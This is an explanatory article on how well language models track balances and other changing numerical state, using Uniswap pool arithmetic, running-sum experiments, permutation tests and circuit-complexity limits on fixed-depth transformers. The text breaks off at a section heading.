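# How well language models track balances and other numerical state through program execution

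## What it means to track balances through a program

A program's state is the values of all its variables at a given moment. In a program that moves money, these are mostly balances, reserves, prices and totals. Each operation changes some of these numbers, and the next operation starts from the changed ones. State tracking means keeping the state correct through a series of operations. A computer does this when it runs the program, and a person can do it slowly with the code and a pencil. A large language model, which is trained to predict the next token (a short piece of text) in a sequence, can also do it, though only testing can establish how reliably and for how many steps.

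*Beyond the Autoregressive Horizon* (2026), a survey of models for code, argues that next-token training captures statistical correlations in the text of programs rather than the effect of each line on the data. A program's text usually doesn't contain the balances after the third transfer, so a model has to work them out. A model might still learn to do this in order to predict text, but the objection explains why researchers use execution traces, which list each line a program executes and the state after it. To make a trace, researchers run code on chosen inputs and save the contents of memory at each step. A trace can serve as an answer key for a test or as training material.

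In *Learning State-Tracking from Code Using Linear RNNs*, Siems, Grazzi and colleagues (2026) compare state tracking to the shell game, where a player watches cups change places and has to say where the ball is. They also point out that real code can be harder to track. The player sees every swap, but a program may branch on a random number or on outside data, and then a reader can only keep a list of possible states with a probability for each. In the pool example below, every operation is visible and each step has exactly one right answer.

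### Contracts, tokens and very large whole numbers

A smart contract is a program that runs on a blockchain, which is a ledger with identical copies on many computers. *Introduction to smart contracts*, a page of Ethereum's documentation, describes a contract as code and data stored at one address, and uses a vending machine as an example. The machine starts with 100 cupcakes and the buyer with none. When the buyer orders three, the contract checks that the buyer has paid enough and that three are in stock, then subtracts three from the machine's balance and adds three to the buyer's, which changes the state to 97 and 3.

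The sum is still 100. A condition like this, which must hold before and after every operation, is called an invariant. An invariant applies to a particular set of operations. This one does not cover the refill function, which the owner of the cupcake machine can call to add new cupcakes, raising the sum above 100.

Token contracts work similarly. ERC-20 is Ethereum's standard for interchangeable tokens, and the basic version printed in *Understand the ERC-20 token smart contract* consists mostly of a table of balances, one per address, and a figure for the total supply. A transfer checks that the sender has enough, then subtracts the amount from the sender's balance and adds it to the recipient's. The balances should therefore always add up to the total supply.

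These tables are awkward for a language model because their entries are so large. Solidity, the programming language of both examples, does not fully support fractions, so a token contract counts in very small units, usually 10^18 to one token. OpenZeppelin publishes a library of ready-made contracts, and its *ERC-20* gives the example of an account with 1,000 tokens, whose stored balance is 1 followed by 21 zeros, a 22-digit number. The decimal point appears only when wallets and exchanges display a balance, while the contract does all its arithmetic with the long whole numbers.

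In Solidity, dividing one integer variable by another gives an integer, rounded towards zero, as Solidity's *Types* page specifies. Balances are never negative, so dividing them rounds down, and 7 divided by 2 gives 3. The remainder is lost unless the programmer has provided for it.

### One pool, two trades

A constant-product pool is a contract that holds reserves of two tokens and lets anyone exchange one for the other. Uniswap, an exchange made up of such pools, states its rule as x * y = k, where x and y are the two reserves and k is a number that trades must not change. If a trader adds an amount d to reserve x, the rule sets the payout p of the other token by requiring (x + d)(y − p) = xy, so p = yd / (x + d). Since the contract uses whole numbers, it rounds this fraction down.

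For example, suppose a pool holds 1,000 A and 1,000 B and charges no fee, and a trader holds 500 of each. The trader first pays in 100 A and receives floor(1,000 × 100 / 1,100) = floor(90.909…) = 90 B. The pool now holds 1,100 A and 910 B. The trader then pays in 100 B and receives floor(1,100 × 100 / 1,010) = floor(108.91…) = 108 A.

| Moment | Pool A | Pool B | Trader A | Trader B | Product of the reserves |
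|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1,000 | 1,000 | 500 | 500 | 1,000,000 |
| After 100 A in, 90 B out | 1,100 | 910 | 400 | 590 | 1,001,000 |
| After 100 B in, 108 A out | 992 | 1,010 | 508 | 490 | 1,001,920 |

The table is a coarse execution trace, with one row per trade instead of one per line of code. Two invariants hold throughout. The pool and trader together hold 1,500 A and 1,500 B in every row, because a trade only moves tokens. The product of the pool's reserves also never falls.

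The product does rise a little. The formula x * y = k describes the ideal case, in which the product stays constant. *Uniswap v2 Core* (Adams, Zinsmeister and Robinson, 2020), the technical paper on the exchange's second version, states the invariant as a product that "cannot decrease". In the example, the increase comes entirely from rounding the payout down, which leaves the fraction in the pool. The increase equals the remainder from the division. In the first trade, 100,000 divided by 1,100 is 90 with a remainder of 1,000, and the product rises by 1,000. In the second trade, the remainder and the increase are both 920.

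Real Uniswap pools also charge a 0.3% fee. *An analysis of Uniswap markets* (2019) includes this fee in the rule. The payout is calculated from the payment minus the fee, but the whole payment goes into the reserves, so the fee also makes the product grow. With these numbers, the fee lowers the two payouts to about 90.66 and 108.62 before rounding, so the trader still gets 90 and 108.

At realistic scale, the fee would matter but the rounding hardly would. If each token were divided into 10^18 units, the first fee-free payout would be 90,909,090,909,090,909,090 units, the result of dividing a 42-digit number by a 22-digit one. The trader loses less than one unit to rounding, a negligible amount. But tracking the exact state requires getting all twenty digits right, because the next division uses them.

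The result also depends on when the rounding happens. *Uniswap-v2 Contract Walk-Through* (Pomerantz, 2021), an annotated reading of the code, includes a fee-free table in decimals that passes through nearly the same states. In that table, the pool reaches 1,100 and 909.09, and the next trader pays in 100 and gets 109.01, which rounds down to 109. The whole-number pool pays out 108, because it kept the fraction of a B from the first trade and started the second with 910. Carrying the decimals through and rounding only at the end therefore gives the wrong answer, even though the arithmetic is more precise.

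### How a slip spreads, and which checks catch it

Someone working through the first trade could easily write 91 B where the contract pays 90, because ordinary rounding turns 90.909 into 91, and so does a slightly different reading of the rule. Tranquilli and Gupta (2025), in *Formal State-Machine Models for Uniswap v3 Concentrated-Liquidity AMMs*, analyse a simplified pool that rounds down the remaining reserve instead of the payout. With the numbers here, 1,000,000 / 1,100 is 909.09, so the pool keeps 909 B and the trader receives 91. They prove that each trade in such a pool can lower the product, but never by more than the new reserve of the incoming token (1,100 in this case). Moving the rounding therefore changes the resulting state and weakens the invariant.

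With 91 paid out, the reserves are 1,100 and 909. Their product has fallen by 100 to 999,900, which breaks the product invariant. Checking the total of B doesn't reveal the error, since 909 in the pool and 591 with the trader still make 1,500. The second trade then starts from the wrong reserve, so it pays out floor(1,100 × 100 / 1,009) = 109 instead of 108, and all four final balances are off by one.

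The second calculation in that faulty run is correct for the reserves it starts from: 1,100 and 909 give a payout of 109. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) separates step accuracy from task accuracy. Step accuracy measures how often a single state update is correct, whether or not the state before it was. Task accuracy measures how often a whole sequence contains no mistakes. The faulty run has one correct step out of two and fails as a task.

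The result of the product check also depends on when it is run. After the second trade, the faulty product is 991 × 1,009 = 999,919, up from 999,900, so testing only the latest trade finds nothing wrong. The actual contract runs the check at every trade, and as Pomerantz explains, a swap that would lower the product makes the whole transaction fail and undoes all its changes. A language model writing out the same run has no such safeguard unless someone adds one.

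Other mistakes satisfy both invariants. If the payout is 89 instead of 90, the totals still hold and the product rises to 1,002,100. The product rule only prevents the pool from paying too much. In Uniswap's second version, the caller states how much to take out, and the core contract checks only that it isn't too much. Pomerantz therefore warns that people who call the contract directly can't cheat the pool but can lose money by mistake.

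Or suppose a second trader starts with nothing, and the 90 B from the first trade is mistakenly credited to that trader. The pool then has 910 B, the first trader 500 and the second 90. The total of 1,500 and the product of 1,001,000 are both correct, but the wrong trader has the 90 B. This mistake is plausible because Uniswap's swap function takes the recipient's address as a separate input, and the sender and recipient may legitimately differ. Since the totals are right, the error shows up only when each account's balance is compared with its correct value.

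### Four abilities that look like one

When someone reports that a model "understands" a contract like this, they may mean any of several things.

Part of tracking balances is reading the rule from the code. Uniswap's payout function applies a 0.3% fee by multiplying by 997 in one place and by 1,000 in another, because Solidity can't multiply by 0.997, and the reader has to recognise the fee from those two numbers. The reader also has to notice which balances the rule uses. The pool stores its own record of the reserves, separate from its balances in the two token contracts, and the record and the balances can differ when somebody sends tokens to the pool without trading.

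Carrying out a single calculation is a separate skill from stating the rule. Given 1,100, 910 and a payment of 100 B, the model must produce 108. It can state the rule correctly and still write 109, or be good at division without knowing which division the code calls for.

State tracking in the strict sense is carrying the result forward, so the second trade has to start from 1,100 and 910. A model that goes back to the opening reserves gets 90, and one that updates A but forgets to update B gets 100. Both calculate correctly but use stale numbers. Sinha and colleagues tested looking up a number and adding numbers separately from keeping a running total, which needs both, and the models were much more accurate on either part alone. Errors also compound with each step, so a small weakness does more harm in a long run than in a short one. A model that writes out a whole trace must first reproduce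 the next operation correctly and then update the state. *Debugging code world models* (2026) separates these two tasks by supplying the correct operation at every step, a method called teacher forcing.

Of the four, judging only the direction of a change is the easiest to mistake for the others. The price of A in terms of B is the B reserve divided by the A reserve. When a trader pays in A and takes out B, the pool ends up with more A and less B, so the price of A falls. This is clear without calculating that the trader takes out 90 B. The faulty run, which gets 91, still has the right direction, since the price drops from 1 to 0.826 instead of 0.827. DeFiScope, a detector of price manipulation by Zhong, Xie and colleagues (2025), relies on this kind of judgement, and its prompt tells the model that there is no need for quantitative calculation. That may well be the right design for a detector,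 but a good result on such a task is not evidence that the model could have produced the balances.

### How a model gets to its answer

The same model can track the pool well or badly depending on how people prompt, train or equip it. In direct answering, the prompt asks only for the final value, so the model has to produce the final reserves of 992 and 1,010 without first writing down the intermediate values, 90 and 910.

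Chain of thought is the intermediate steps a model writes before its answer, either because the prompt asks for them or because it was trained to write them. Here the model would write the first payout and the new reserves, then use those numbers to calculate the second payout. The written steps work like an execution trace that the model produces itself, and later steps may repeat any mistake in them.

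Developers train a thinking model to reason at length before it answers, using reinforcement learning, a method that rewards outputs with good results. The model writes out its working without being asked, and often writes much more of it than other models do.

Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on examples of a particular task. Because it changes the model itself, it can be combined with any way of prompting. For example, Zhong and colleagues fine-tuned two OpenAI models on simulated swaps in a single constant-product pool, 500 that raised a token's price and 500 that lowered it.

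With tool use, the model can call ordinary software, such as a calculator, a Python interpreter or a simulated blockchain, and read back the result. A few lines of Python return 90 and 108, and would work just as well with twenty-digit balances. The software does the division and stores the state, but the model still has to read the rule correctly and write the right call.

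## Keeping a running total over many steps

Each trade in a constant-product pool requires a division and changes four balances. Sinha and colleagues built a much easier test, in which the model only has to look up values and add them to a single running total.

Each prompt contains a dictionary of 100 common five-letter words, each paired with a whole number from −99 to 99. The total starts at zero. At every turn the user names one or more words, and the model has to look up their values, add them to the total and reply with the result. In one example, *alarm* has the value 88 and *coach* −31, so the first reply should be 57. The next two words, *doubt* and *cable*, have the values −64 and −32, which takes the total to −39. The values cover a wide range so that a later error is unlikely to cancel an earlier one.

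The running-sum task is designed to separate execution from planning. Planning means deciding which steps to take and in what order, and execution means carrying them out. The user supplies the plan by giving the words to look up, and the prompt includes a dictionary with all the knowledge needed, so a wrong total can't come from a bad strategy or a missing fact.

This mattered because of a 2025 dispute over *The Illusion of Thinking*, a paper on how thinking models fail at puzzles once the puzzles get long enough. Sinha and colleagues point out that those models followed the correct plan for many steps from the start. They suspect that the models then made mistakes carrying it out, which is a different weakness from being unable to reason.

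Replaying a ledger is a similar task because the transactions arrive in a fixed order. But the test doesn't require reading rules from code, so a model that does well on it may still fail on a real contract.

### From step accuracy to horizon length

Suppose a model gets each step right with probability p, whatever happened before. The chance of two correct steps in a row is p × p, and the chance of H correct steps is p^H. To find the length at which task accuracy has dropped to some level s, set p^H = s and take logarithms of both sides. This gives H × ln(p) = ln(s), and therefore H = ln(s) / ln(p). Rounding up to whole steps gives these horizons:

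| Step accuracy | Horizon at 50% task accuracy | Horizon at 80% task accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 7 | 3 |
| 0.99 | 69 | 23 |
| 0.999 | 693 | 224 |
| 0.9999 | 6,932 | 2,232 |

When p is close to 1, the 50% horizon is roughly 0.69 divided by the error rate, so halving the error rate doubles the horizon. The illusion in the paper's title is that an improvement from 99% to 99.9% looks tiny on a benchmark of short questions, even though it makes the horizon ten times as long.

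The derivation assumes that step accuracy stays constant, that each step succeeds or fails independently of the others, and that the model never corrects itself, so one mistake ruins the run. The AI researcher Yann LeCun made similar assumptions in a 2023 talk with a slide headed "Autoregressive LLMs are Doomed". *Long-Horizon State Tracking in LLMs* (Pai and Xian, 2026) cites a hash computed through 196 dependent tool calls as evidence against this pessimism. Sinha and colleagues use the assumptions only to build intuition, and in their own experiments step accuracy fell as the runs went on.

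Accuracy falls in other settings too. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) studies agents, which are models that act over many steps, usually through software tools. Across its long runs, mean step accuracy dropped from 0.58 in the first third to 0.44 in the last.

The formula can be too pessimistic as well as too optimistic. *Beyond pass@1* (2026) compares ten models on agent tasks of different lengths. One of them, Qwen3 30B, completed 75.8% of the short tasks. The long tasks are about four times as long, so independent errors would give a success rate of 0.758^4, or about 33%, but it completed only 22.2%. The average over all ten models fell from 76.3% on the short tasks to 50.5% on the long ones, whereas 0.763^4 is about 34%. This comparison is rough because an average hides large differences between models, but it suggests that the group as a whole did better than the formula predicts. Agents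 can sometimes recover from a mistake, which the formula doesn't account for.

How often they recover is harder to establish. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, used a language model to annotate 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems. The error that led to the failure entered at a median of 18% of the way through the run. In 72% of the runs, the record contained evidence against the error before the failure, but in most of those cases no agent acted on it. When agents did respond, they never removed the faulty state. However, the sample contains only failures, so it excludes any run in which an agent caught its mistake and went on to succeed.

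In the running-sum task, a later recovery doesn't count, because a single wrong total is enough to fail the run.

### A near-perfect first step

In their main experiment, Sinha and colleagues used two families of openly available models, Qwen3, with 4 to 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), and Gemma3, with 4 to 27 billion. The user named one word per turn, and the models had to reply with the running total without any written working or thinking first.

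All but the two smallest models got the first step right almost every time, but the best of them, Qwen3-32B, fell below 50% task accuracy within 15 turns, a drop that a single-step benchmark would have missed. If step accuracy were constant, it would have to be about 95.5% for task accuracy to reach 50% at 15 turns, which is well below what the first step suggests.

Larger models in each family lasted for more turns, even though the task requires no extra knowledge and most of the smaller models could already do a single step.

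The researchers then tested the parts of the task separately. The models stayed almost perfect over many turns when they only had to look up values or only had to add. When the user supplied the number and the model added it to its own previous total, accuracy declined slowly, and much less than in the full task. Carrying the total therefore causes some errors by itself, and many more when the model also has to look up a value in the same step. This is a problem for ledgers, where almost every step requires the model to find the right account and then change its balance.

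### Mistakes that lead to more mistakes

Two likely reasons why step accuracy falls during a run are that the context gets longer and that it fills up with the model's own wrong answers. To tell these apart, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier replies with their own in the same format, made a chosen share of them wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100. If all the replacements are correct, any drop since turn 1 must come from length. If accuracy drops further as the share of wrong replies rises, the errors must be responsible.

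Step accuracy measures whether each update is correct given the previous total, so a planted error doesn't automatically make the next answer wrong. Even so, accuracy at turn 100 kept falling as the share of wrong replies rose, an effect the researchers call self-conditioning.

The proposed explanation is that language models have a useful tendency to follow the pattern of worked examples in a prompt. A history full of wrong sums is also a set of examples, so its most likely continuation may be another wrong sum. This would also explain why larger models aren't immune, since they are better at continuing patterns. With a clean history, three models of more than 200 billion parameters (Kimi K2, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-235B) were nearly perfect at turn 100, so size had largely solved the problem of length, at least up to that point. Their accuracy still fell when the history contained planted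 errors.

However, self-conditioning can't explain Qwen3-32B's short horizon, because task accuracy depends only on when the first mistake happens, and until then the history contains no mistakes. Self-conditioning makes further mistakes more likely after the first one. If a ledger has one wrong entry near the start and every later update is correct, an accountant can fix all the later balances by adding back the same difference, but this doesn't work if new errors keep appearing.

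The Qwen3 models did not self-condition when thinking was switched on. Their accuracy at turn 100 stayed level even when every earlier answer in the history was wrong. One possible reason is that reinforcement learning rewards correct results, which may weaken the tendency to produce the most likely continuation. Another is that the test software deletes the thinking from earlier turns, so the model handles each new turn more independently. The researchers read the thinking and found that the models didn't refer back to their previous totals. Presumably the models rebuilt the sum from the words named so far, which avoids inherited errors but takes more work at every turn. The experiment covered only one family of models, so other thinking models may behave differently.

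Gemma3 models using ordinary chain of thought still got worse as the share of planted errors rose, even when the researchers added matching faulty working to the history. Telling models to recheck the old total before each update helped Gemma3 in the early turns, but the extra text used up the available context sooner. Rechecking hardly helped the Qwen3 thinking models, which sometimes made new arithmetic mistakes while doing it. Taking a majority vote over several attempts brought only a small improvement.

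When Sinha and colleagues kept only the most recent turns in the context, accuracy improved, and keeping fewer turns improved it more. The model can still keep a running sum this way because it needs only the last total and the next words. But removing old turns also shortens the context, so it's unclear how much of the gain came from hiding the model's earlier errors.

The researchers also looked for self-conditioning in annotated failures from three agent benchmarks. They judged that roughly 20% to 48% of the failures, depending on the benchmark, resembled it. The estimate is loose because it is often a matter of opinion whether a step in such a task was correct.

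### When the error is also in the database

In the running-sum test, the total exists only in the conversation. An agent that handles accounts also changes a database, and editing the conversation doesn't undo those changes.

Pakhomov, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error*, tested how models continue after a wrong value enters the stored state. They froze agents at 319 such points and let two newer models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, continue from there. When a note named the mistake and gave the right value, 66% of the next few entries ended up correct, compared with 51% when the note contained no information. The researchers also tried rewriting the history as if the agent had entered the right value, while leaving the wrong one in storage. This lowered the share of correct entries from 50% with the original history to 44%.

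A second experiment used simulated everyday apps and varied the receipt an agent gets after writing to a database. When the write had not taken effect, agents completed 28% of tasks if the receipt reported success and 45% if it reported failure. When the write had taken effect, they completed 49% with a success receipt and 38% with a failure receipt.

The advice to keep the history clean applies less well to balances, because correcting the transcript doesn't change the balance stored in the contract. If a corrected transcript shows that the pool paid out 90 B but the stored balance doesn't reflect that, the next trade will still use the stored balance. The transcript should record both the error and the current stored balance.

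### How many additions fit into one answer

Sinha and colleagues also ran a version in which the user names all the words at once and the model gives only the final sum. They searched for the longest list each model could add up correctly at least 80% of the time.

Without chain of thought, no model, including DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2, got past about six words. A network with a fixed number of layers can do only a limited amount of sequential work before it answers, and writing out steps lets it do more. Thinking models did far better, with limits of 120 words for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 384 for Grok 4, 432 for Claude Sonnet 4 and 2,176 for GPT-5. If the horizon formula held exactly, GPT-5 would be making about one uncorrected mistake in 10,000 additions, and Gemini 2.5 Pro about one in 540. The budget allowed only 20 to 50 runs for each of the leading models, so small differences, such as the one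 between Grok 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, may not mean much.

Another limitation of the task is that a network could in principle add up the whole list in parallel without tracking a total, because the order of additions doesn't matter. The researchers therefore repeated the test with chains of 2 × 2 matrices, where changing the order changes the product. Even the largest models failed to multiply two matrices without written working, but with thinking they managed much longer chains. Order also matters for trades in a pool, because each payout depends on the reserves left by the previous trade.

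All these limits are for models released in 2025, so they are weak evidence of what the strongest models can do at the end of 2026. The closest tests on later models use different tasks.

Hou, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *WMIP*, tested 18 models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, on tracking point balances. Three people start with some points, then gain points, lose them or give them to each other. In one item, Leo has 15 points, receives 2 from Carol, loses 2 and then loses 3, which leaves 12. The models had to reply with only the final number, in at most 16 tokens.

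Under these conditions, the models answered 84.9% of single-update questions correctly, but only 31.7% of those with three to seven updates. With 50 or more updates, no model scored above 10%. When the researchers asked for written steps and allowed a longer answer, accuracy on the short ledgers rose to 88.0%. Twelve of the 18 models then got all 60 questions right, and three very small models made nearly all the remaining errors.

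Without written steps, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored zero because the 16-token limit cut off every answer. It got all 60 right with a higher limit. GPT-5.2, with its reasoning switched off, got 56 right within the 16-token limit. Hou and colleagues tested written steps only on ledgers with three to seven updates, so their results don't show how long a ledger the models could handle that way.

Written steps don't help with every kind of total. *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models* (Dai and Fan, 2026) tests 205 models, including Claude Fable 5 and Claude Sonnet 5 from 2026, on counting a row of identical items, such as the letter *a* repeated with commas in between. Exact counting typically broke down at about 50 items, though the best model reached 627 and Claude Fable 5 reached 317. Comparing the same models with reasoning on and off showed no median gain from reasoning.

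Dai and Fan argue that a written number helps only if the model can connect it to a place in the text. A model that writes "40" partway along a row of identical letters has no way to find the fortieth letter again. A list of named updates gives the model places it can find again. On tasks with such lists, three models they tested handled loads up to several times their counting limits.

### A counter that holds for 400 steps

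*Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (Serval, October 2026) seems at first to contradict the running-sum result. The study gave Qwen3-8B, with thinking off, a ledger of 400 records, one per message. Each record contained a short code, two whole numbers and a random string. For most records, the model had to reply with the number of records so far, the code, the sum of the two numbers and a copy of the string. If the code had appeared before, it had to report a duplicate instead. The model's replies, including any mistakes, stayed in the history.

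Serval ran 20 ledgers on each of two machines, a total of 8,000 steps per machine, and the count of records was never wrong. But Qwen3-32B, a model four times the size, failed to keep a running sum for 15 turns in half of its runs.

The results are compatible because the steps are different. For the running sum, the model has to look up a value in a dictionary of 100 words and add a number of up to two digits to the total. For the counter, it only has to add one to the number at the start of its previous reply. A model can produce 213 after 211 and 212 just by continuing the pattern. Serval calls the counter trivial and warns against applying the result to totals that need arithmetic.

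The same ledgers give a hint of how long a model could keep such a total correct. On one of the machines, Qwen3-8B got the code or the sum wrong in about 0.8% of the records where it had to give them. These errors didn't affect later records, because each sum concerned only one record. If they had all been errors in a total carried from record to record, they would have compounded, and the formula would put the 50% horizon at about 90 steps.

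Even the simple counter was reliable only under favourable conditions. The 4-billion-parameter model miscounted in 14 of 20 runs. When Serval placed a block of irrelevant text before each record, the 8-billion-parameter model miscounted in all 20 runs on both machines. On one machine, 5,072 of the 8,000 replies had the wrong count. The same text had no clear effect on the codes and sums, which the model could get from the current message alone.

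In another experiment, Serval changed a single count in the history, at about step 100, to a value ten too high. In all 20 runs, the model continued from the wrong number and made every later update correctly, so its count was still exactly ten too high 16 to 20 steps later. This differs from the self-conditioning in the running sum, where many planted errors led to new ones. After a single jump, each line of the history still follows from the one before, so the history still shows a pattern of correct counting.

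A reminder of the true count before every later message brought all 20 runs back to it within two steps. With the irrelevant text present, no run with the reminder had a counter error over 200 steps, compared with 15 of 20 runs without it and 19 of 20 with neutral text of the same length. A single reminder after the first error was much less reliable. Five of the 15 runs that received it never returned to the true count, and four recovered for a while and then went wrong again.

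The test software supplied the correct count in these reminders by counting the messages it had sent, which is easy for software. To give a model the same help with pool reserves, someone would have to run code that already computes the reserves.

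## Following variables that keep changing places

In the running-sum test, one number keeps changing, and the order of the changes doesn't affect the result. Another test moves fixed numbers between variables. A short Python program assigns whole numbers to five variables, a to e, then repeatedly rearranges them with lines such as `a, b, c, d, e = c, e, b, a, d`. The model must give the final value of every variable. Siems and colleagues wrote this code version of the shell game, and Babak Rahmani used it in *Debugging code world models* with programs of 8, 16, 32, 64 and 128 such lines. An answer counts as correct only if all five values are right.

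Suppose a = 5, b = 7 and c = 9, and the first line is `a, b, c = b, c, a`. Python reads everything on the right before it changes anything on the left, so the values become 7, 9, 5. (Someone who works through the assignments one at a time will put 7 into a, then copy that 7 into c, and lose the 5.) The next line, `a, b, c = b, a, c`, swaps the first two values, giving 9, 7, 5. If the two lines run in the opposite order, the result is 5, 9, 7.

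The test requires no arithmetic and no knowledge of contracts, so it comes close to measuring state tracking alone. Lucky guesses are rare but possible. Five different values can be arranged in 120 ways, but Rahmani's example program starts from 8, 4, 7, 8 and 7, which allow only 30 because two of the values repeat.

### Fixed depth and growing programs

Nearly all large language models are transformers, networks that pass every token through the same fixed stack of layers. Within a layer, a transformer processes all positions in the text at once. The number of layers therefore limits how many calculations the model can do in sequence before it produces a token, and a longer program doesn't raise that limit.

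Complexity theorists study this kind of limit with circuits, which are networks of simple gates that operate on ones and zeros. The class TC0 contains the problems that circuits can solve with a fixed depth and a number of gates that grows at most polynomially with the input's length. These circuits may use threshold gates, which test whether at least a given number of their inputs are 1. The class NC1 allows only gates with few inputs, but the depth may grow with the logarithm of the input's length, so doubling the length adds a constant amount of depth. Every problem in TC0 is also in NC1.

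Adding a list of numbers is in TC0 because a fixed number of layers of threshold gates can add a list of any length. Each gate can take in thousands of bits at once and in effect count them.

For permutations, the obvious parallel method is to merge neighbouring lines. The two lines in the example above have the same effect as the single line `a, b, c = c, b, a`, and we can work this out without knowing any of the values. In a program of 128 lines, one round of merging leaves 64 lines, the next leaves 32, and after seven rounds only one is left. Each doubling of the program's length adds one round, so a program of 256 lines needs eight.

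With three variables, there is a way around this. The six possible reorderings correspond to the rotations and flips of an equilateral triangle. *(How) Do Language Models Track State?* (Li, Guo and Andreas, 2025) explains that the final order can be determined by checking whether the number of flips is odd or even and counting the rotations in threes, with each flip reversing the direction of the rotations that follow. Both steps require only counting, so the three-variable problem is in TC0 even though order matters.

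Five is the smallest number of items for which no such trick is known. David Barrington proved in the 1980s that composing permutations of five items is NC1-complete, meaning that every problem in NC1 can be rewritten as this one. A fixed-depth circuit for five items would therefore show that the two classes are equal.

According to *M²RNN* (2026), William Merrill and colleagues proved that transformers without chain of thought can solve only problems in TC0. The proofs assume that the network stores its internal numbers with limited precision. *M²RNN* also notes that evaluating programs is in general at least as hard as the five-item problem, so if TC0 and NC1 differ, no transformer of fixed depth can answer directly for programs of every length. Merrill, Petty and Sabharwal (2024), in *The Illusion of State in State-Space Models*, prove the same limit for two common state-space models.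 These models are an alternative to transformers and carry a summary of the text forward from token to token. Older recurrent networks also carry a state forward but update it more flexibly, and they can solve the five-item problem.

Writing out intermediate steps removes this limit, because each token a model writes becomes part of its input and gives it another pass through all the layers. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) proves that a transformer of constant depth can use T written steps to simulate any circuit with T gates, if the size of its internal vectors can grow with the input. *Reasoning with Latent Thoughts* (2025) reports that one or two layers are enough for permutations. Once the model has written down the five current values, it only has to apply the next line to them, which takes the same amount of work at line 100 as at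 line 1.

These theorems apply as program length grows without limit, so they don't rule out a direct answer at any particular length. Seven rounds of merging cover 128 lines, and large models have dozens of layers, so a large model could in principle solve even the longest program in Rahmani's test without writing out intermediate steps.

### An assumption without a proof

Most complexity theorists believe that TC0 and NC1 differ, but as of mid-2026 nobody had proved it. *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* (January 2026) calls the separation a fundamental open problem. A proof seemed far away. *Depth Lower Bounds for ReLU Networks with Binary Inputs* (June 2026) reports that researchers had no explicit problem they could prove too hard for polynomial-size threshold circuits of every fixed depth, and that they lacked strong results even for depth three.

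That was before AI systems solved a large number of old problems in the field. *Open No More* (Fortnow, 2026) describes 722 manuscripts, released by OpenAI in October, that solve 372 open problems. The three it lists are the unique games conjecture, the removal of randomness from computations with very little memory, and a faster way to multiply matrices. None of them separates TC0 from NC1, though three out of 372 is a small sample. In November, Anthropic and OpenAI released proofs of VP ≠ VNP, which *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen* (Aaronson, 2026) summarises. That result sounds closer, but it concerns circuits that add and multiply, and it doesn't settle whether TC0 and NC1 differ either.

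The separation is probably still unproved, but the field is moving quickly, so a statement from June is weak evidence about December. If the classes turned out to be equal, a fixed-depth method for tracking five variables would exist, but a model would still have to learn it.

### Which balances depend on order

Some financial operations behave like the running sum and others like the shuffled variables. The table shows four pairs of operations, each carried out in both orders. The pool is the fee-free one with 1,000 A and 1,000 B.

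| Two operations | Result in this order | Result in the opposite order |
|---|---|---|
| Ana has 50, receives 30, then pays 10 | Ana has 70 | Ana has 70 |
| Ana has 10 and pays it to Ben, who had nothing; Ben pays 10 to Cleo | Cleo has 10 | Ben's payment fails and he ends with 10 |
| A trader pays 100 A into the pool, then 40 A | The trader gets 121 B | The trader gets 122 B |
| A trader pays 100 A into the pool, then 100 B | The pool holds 992 A and 1,010 B | The pool holds 1,010 A and 992 B |

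Transfers that always succeed can be summed in any order, because the final balance is the opening balance plus everything received minus everything paid. Order matters once a transfer can fail for lack of funds, because whether it goes through depends on the payer's balance at that moment. Adding up all the listed payments then gives the wrong answer if one of them failed.

When two trades go in the same direction, their order affects the total only because of rounding. The trader would otherwise get about 122.8 B in either order. With rounding, trading 100 A and then 40 A gives 90 B and then 31 B, for a total of 121 B, while trading 40 A first gives 38 B and then 84 B, for a total of 122 B. When the trades go in opposite directions, order matters even without rounding.

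A problem can depend on the order of its steps and still be solvable at fixed depth, as the three-variable case shows. The theorems cover permutations and programs in general. A contract, like any other program, can shuffle five variables, so no fixed-depth method works for all contracts if the two classes differ. The theorems don't establish whether such a method exists for the constant-product pool, but they give a reason for caution.

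### Failing at what the theory permits

The theory also doesn't explain why models fail so early. Without written steps, models became unreliable after only a handful of updates, both when Sinha and colleagues had them add up looked-up numbers and when Hou and colleagues had them track point balances. Both tasks are additive, and a fixed-depth network can handle far more updates than that.

Training did not remove the limit seen in those tests. The theorems describe what a model could compute with some choice of weights, but training may never find those weights. As Rahmani writes in the blog-post version of *Debugging code world models*, "expressivity is not learnability". One plausible reason is that training on ordinary text seldom rewards a model for adding up a long list in a single step, since people who write out long sums usually include the intermediate totals.

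Permutation experiments show how much the training signal matters. Li and colleagues trained transformers on a million sequences of 100 permutations to predict the full state after every permutation. The inputs contained only the permutations, so the models had to compute each state without reading the previous one. They learned to do this almost perfectly with both three and five items, on sequences about as long as those in training. Most of these experiments used a model with just 160 million parameters.

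Siems and colleagues gave the models much less information. Their programs contained occasional print statements that revealed part of the state, and the models learned by predicting the next token of the resulting text. When they fine-tuned a Qwen3 model with 0.6 billion parameters on 64-line programs, its accuracy dropped as the prints became less frequent. If the lines reassigned all five variables at once, the model failed with anything less than one print per line. A transformer with 280 million parameters trained from scratch didn't learn the task either.

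On the same data, a recurrent network called DeltaNet learned to track the variables, even on longer programs with fewer prints than it had seen in training, but only after a change to its update rule. DeltaNet stores its state as a table of numbers and multiplies it by a matrix at each token. In the original version, the matrix scales a direction in that table by a factor between 0 and 1, which can shrink the direction or leave it unchanged but can't reverse it. Exchanging two values requires a reversal, because their difference changes sign (7 − 5 becomes 5 − 7). The changed rule makes exchanges possible by letting the factor range from −1 to 1.

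Recurrent networks still have trouble with the partly hidden steps of real code, such as a branch on a random number. Siems and colleagues construct sequences on which a linear recurrent network's representation of the probabilities fades exponentially. The same difficulty arises when a contract gets a price from another contract and that price isn't in the model's input.

### What happens inside the network

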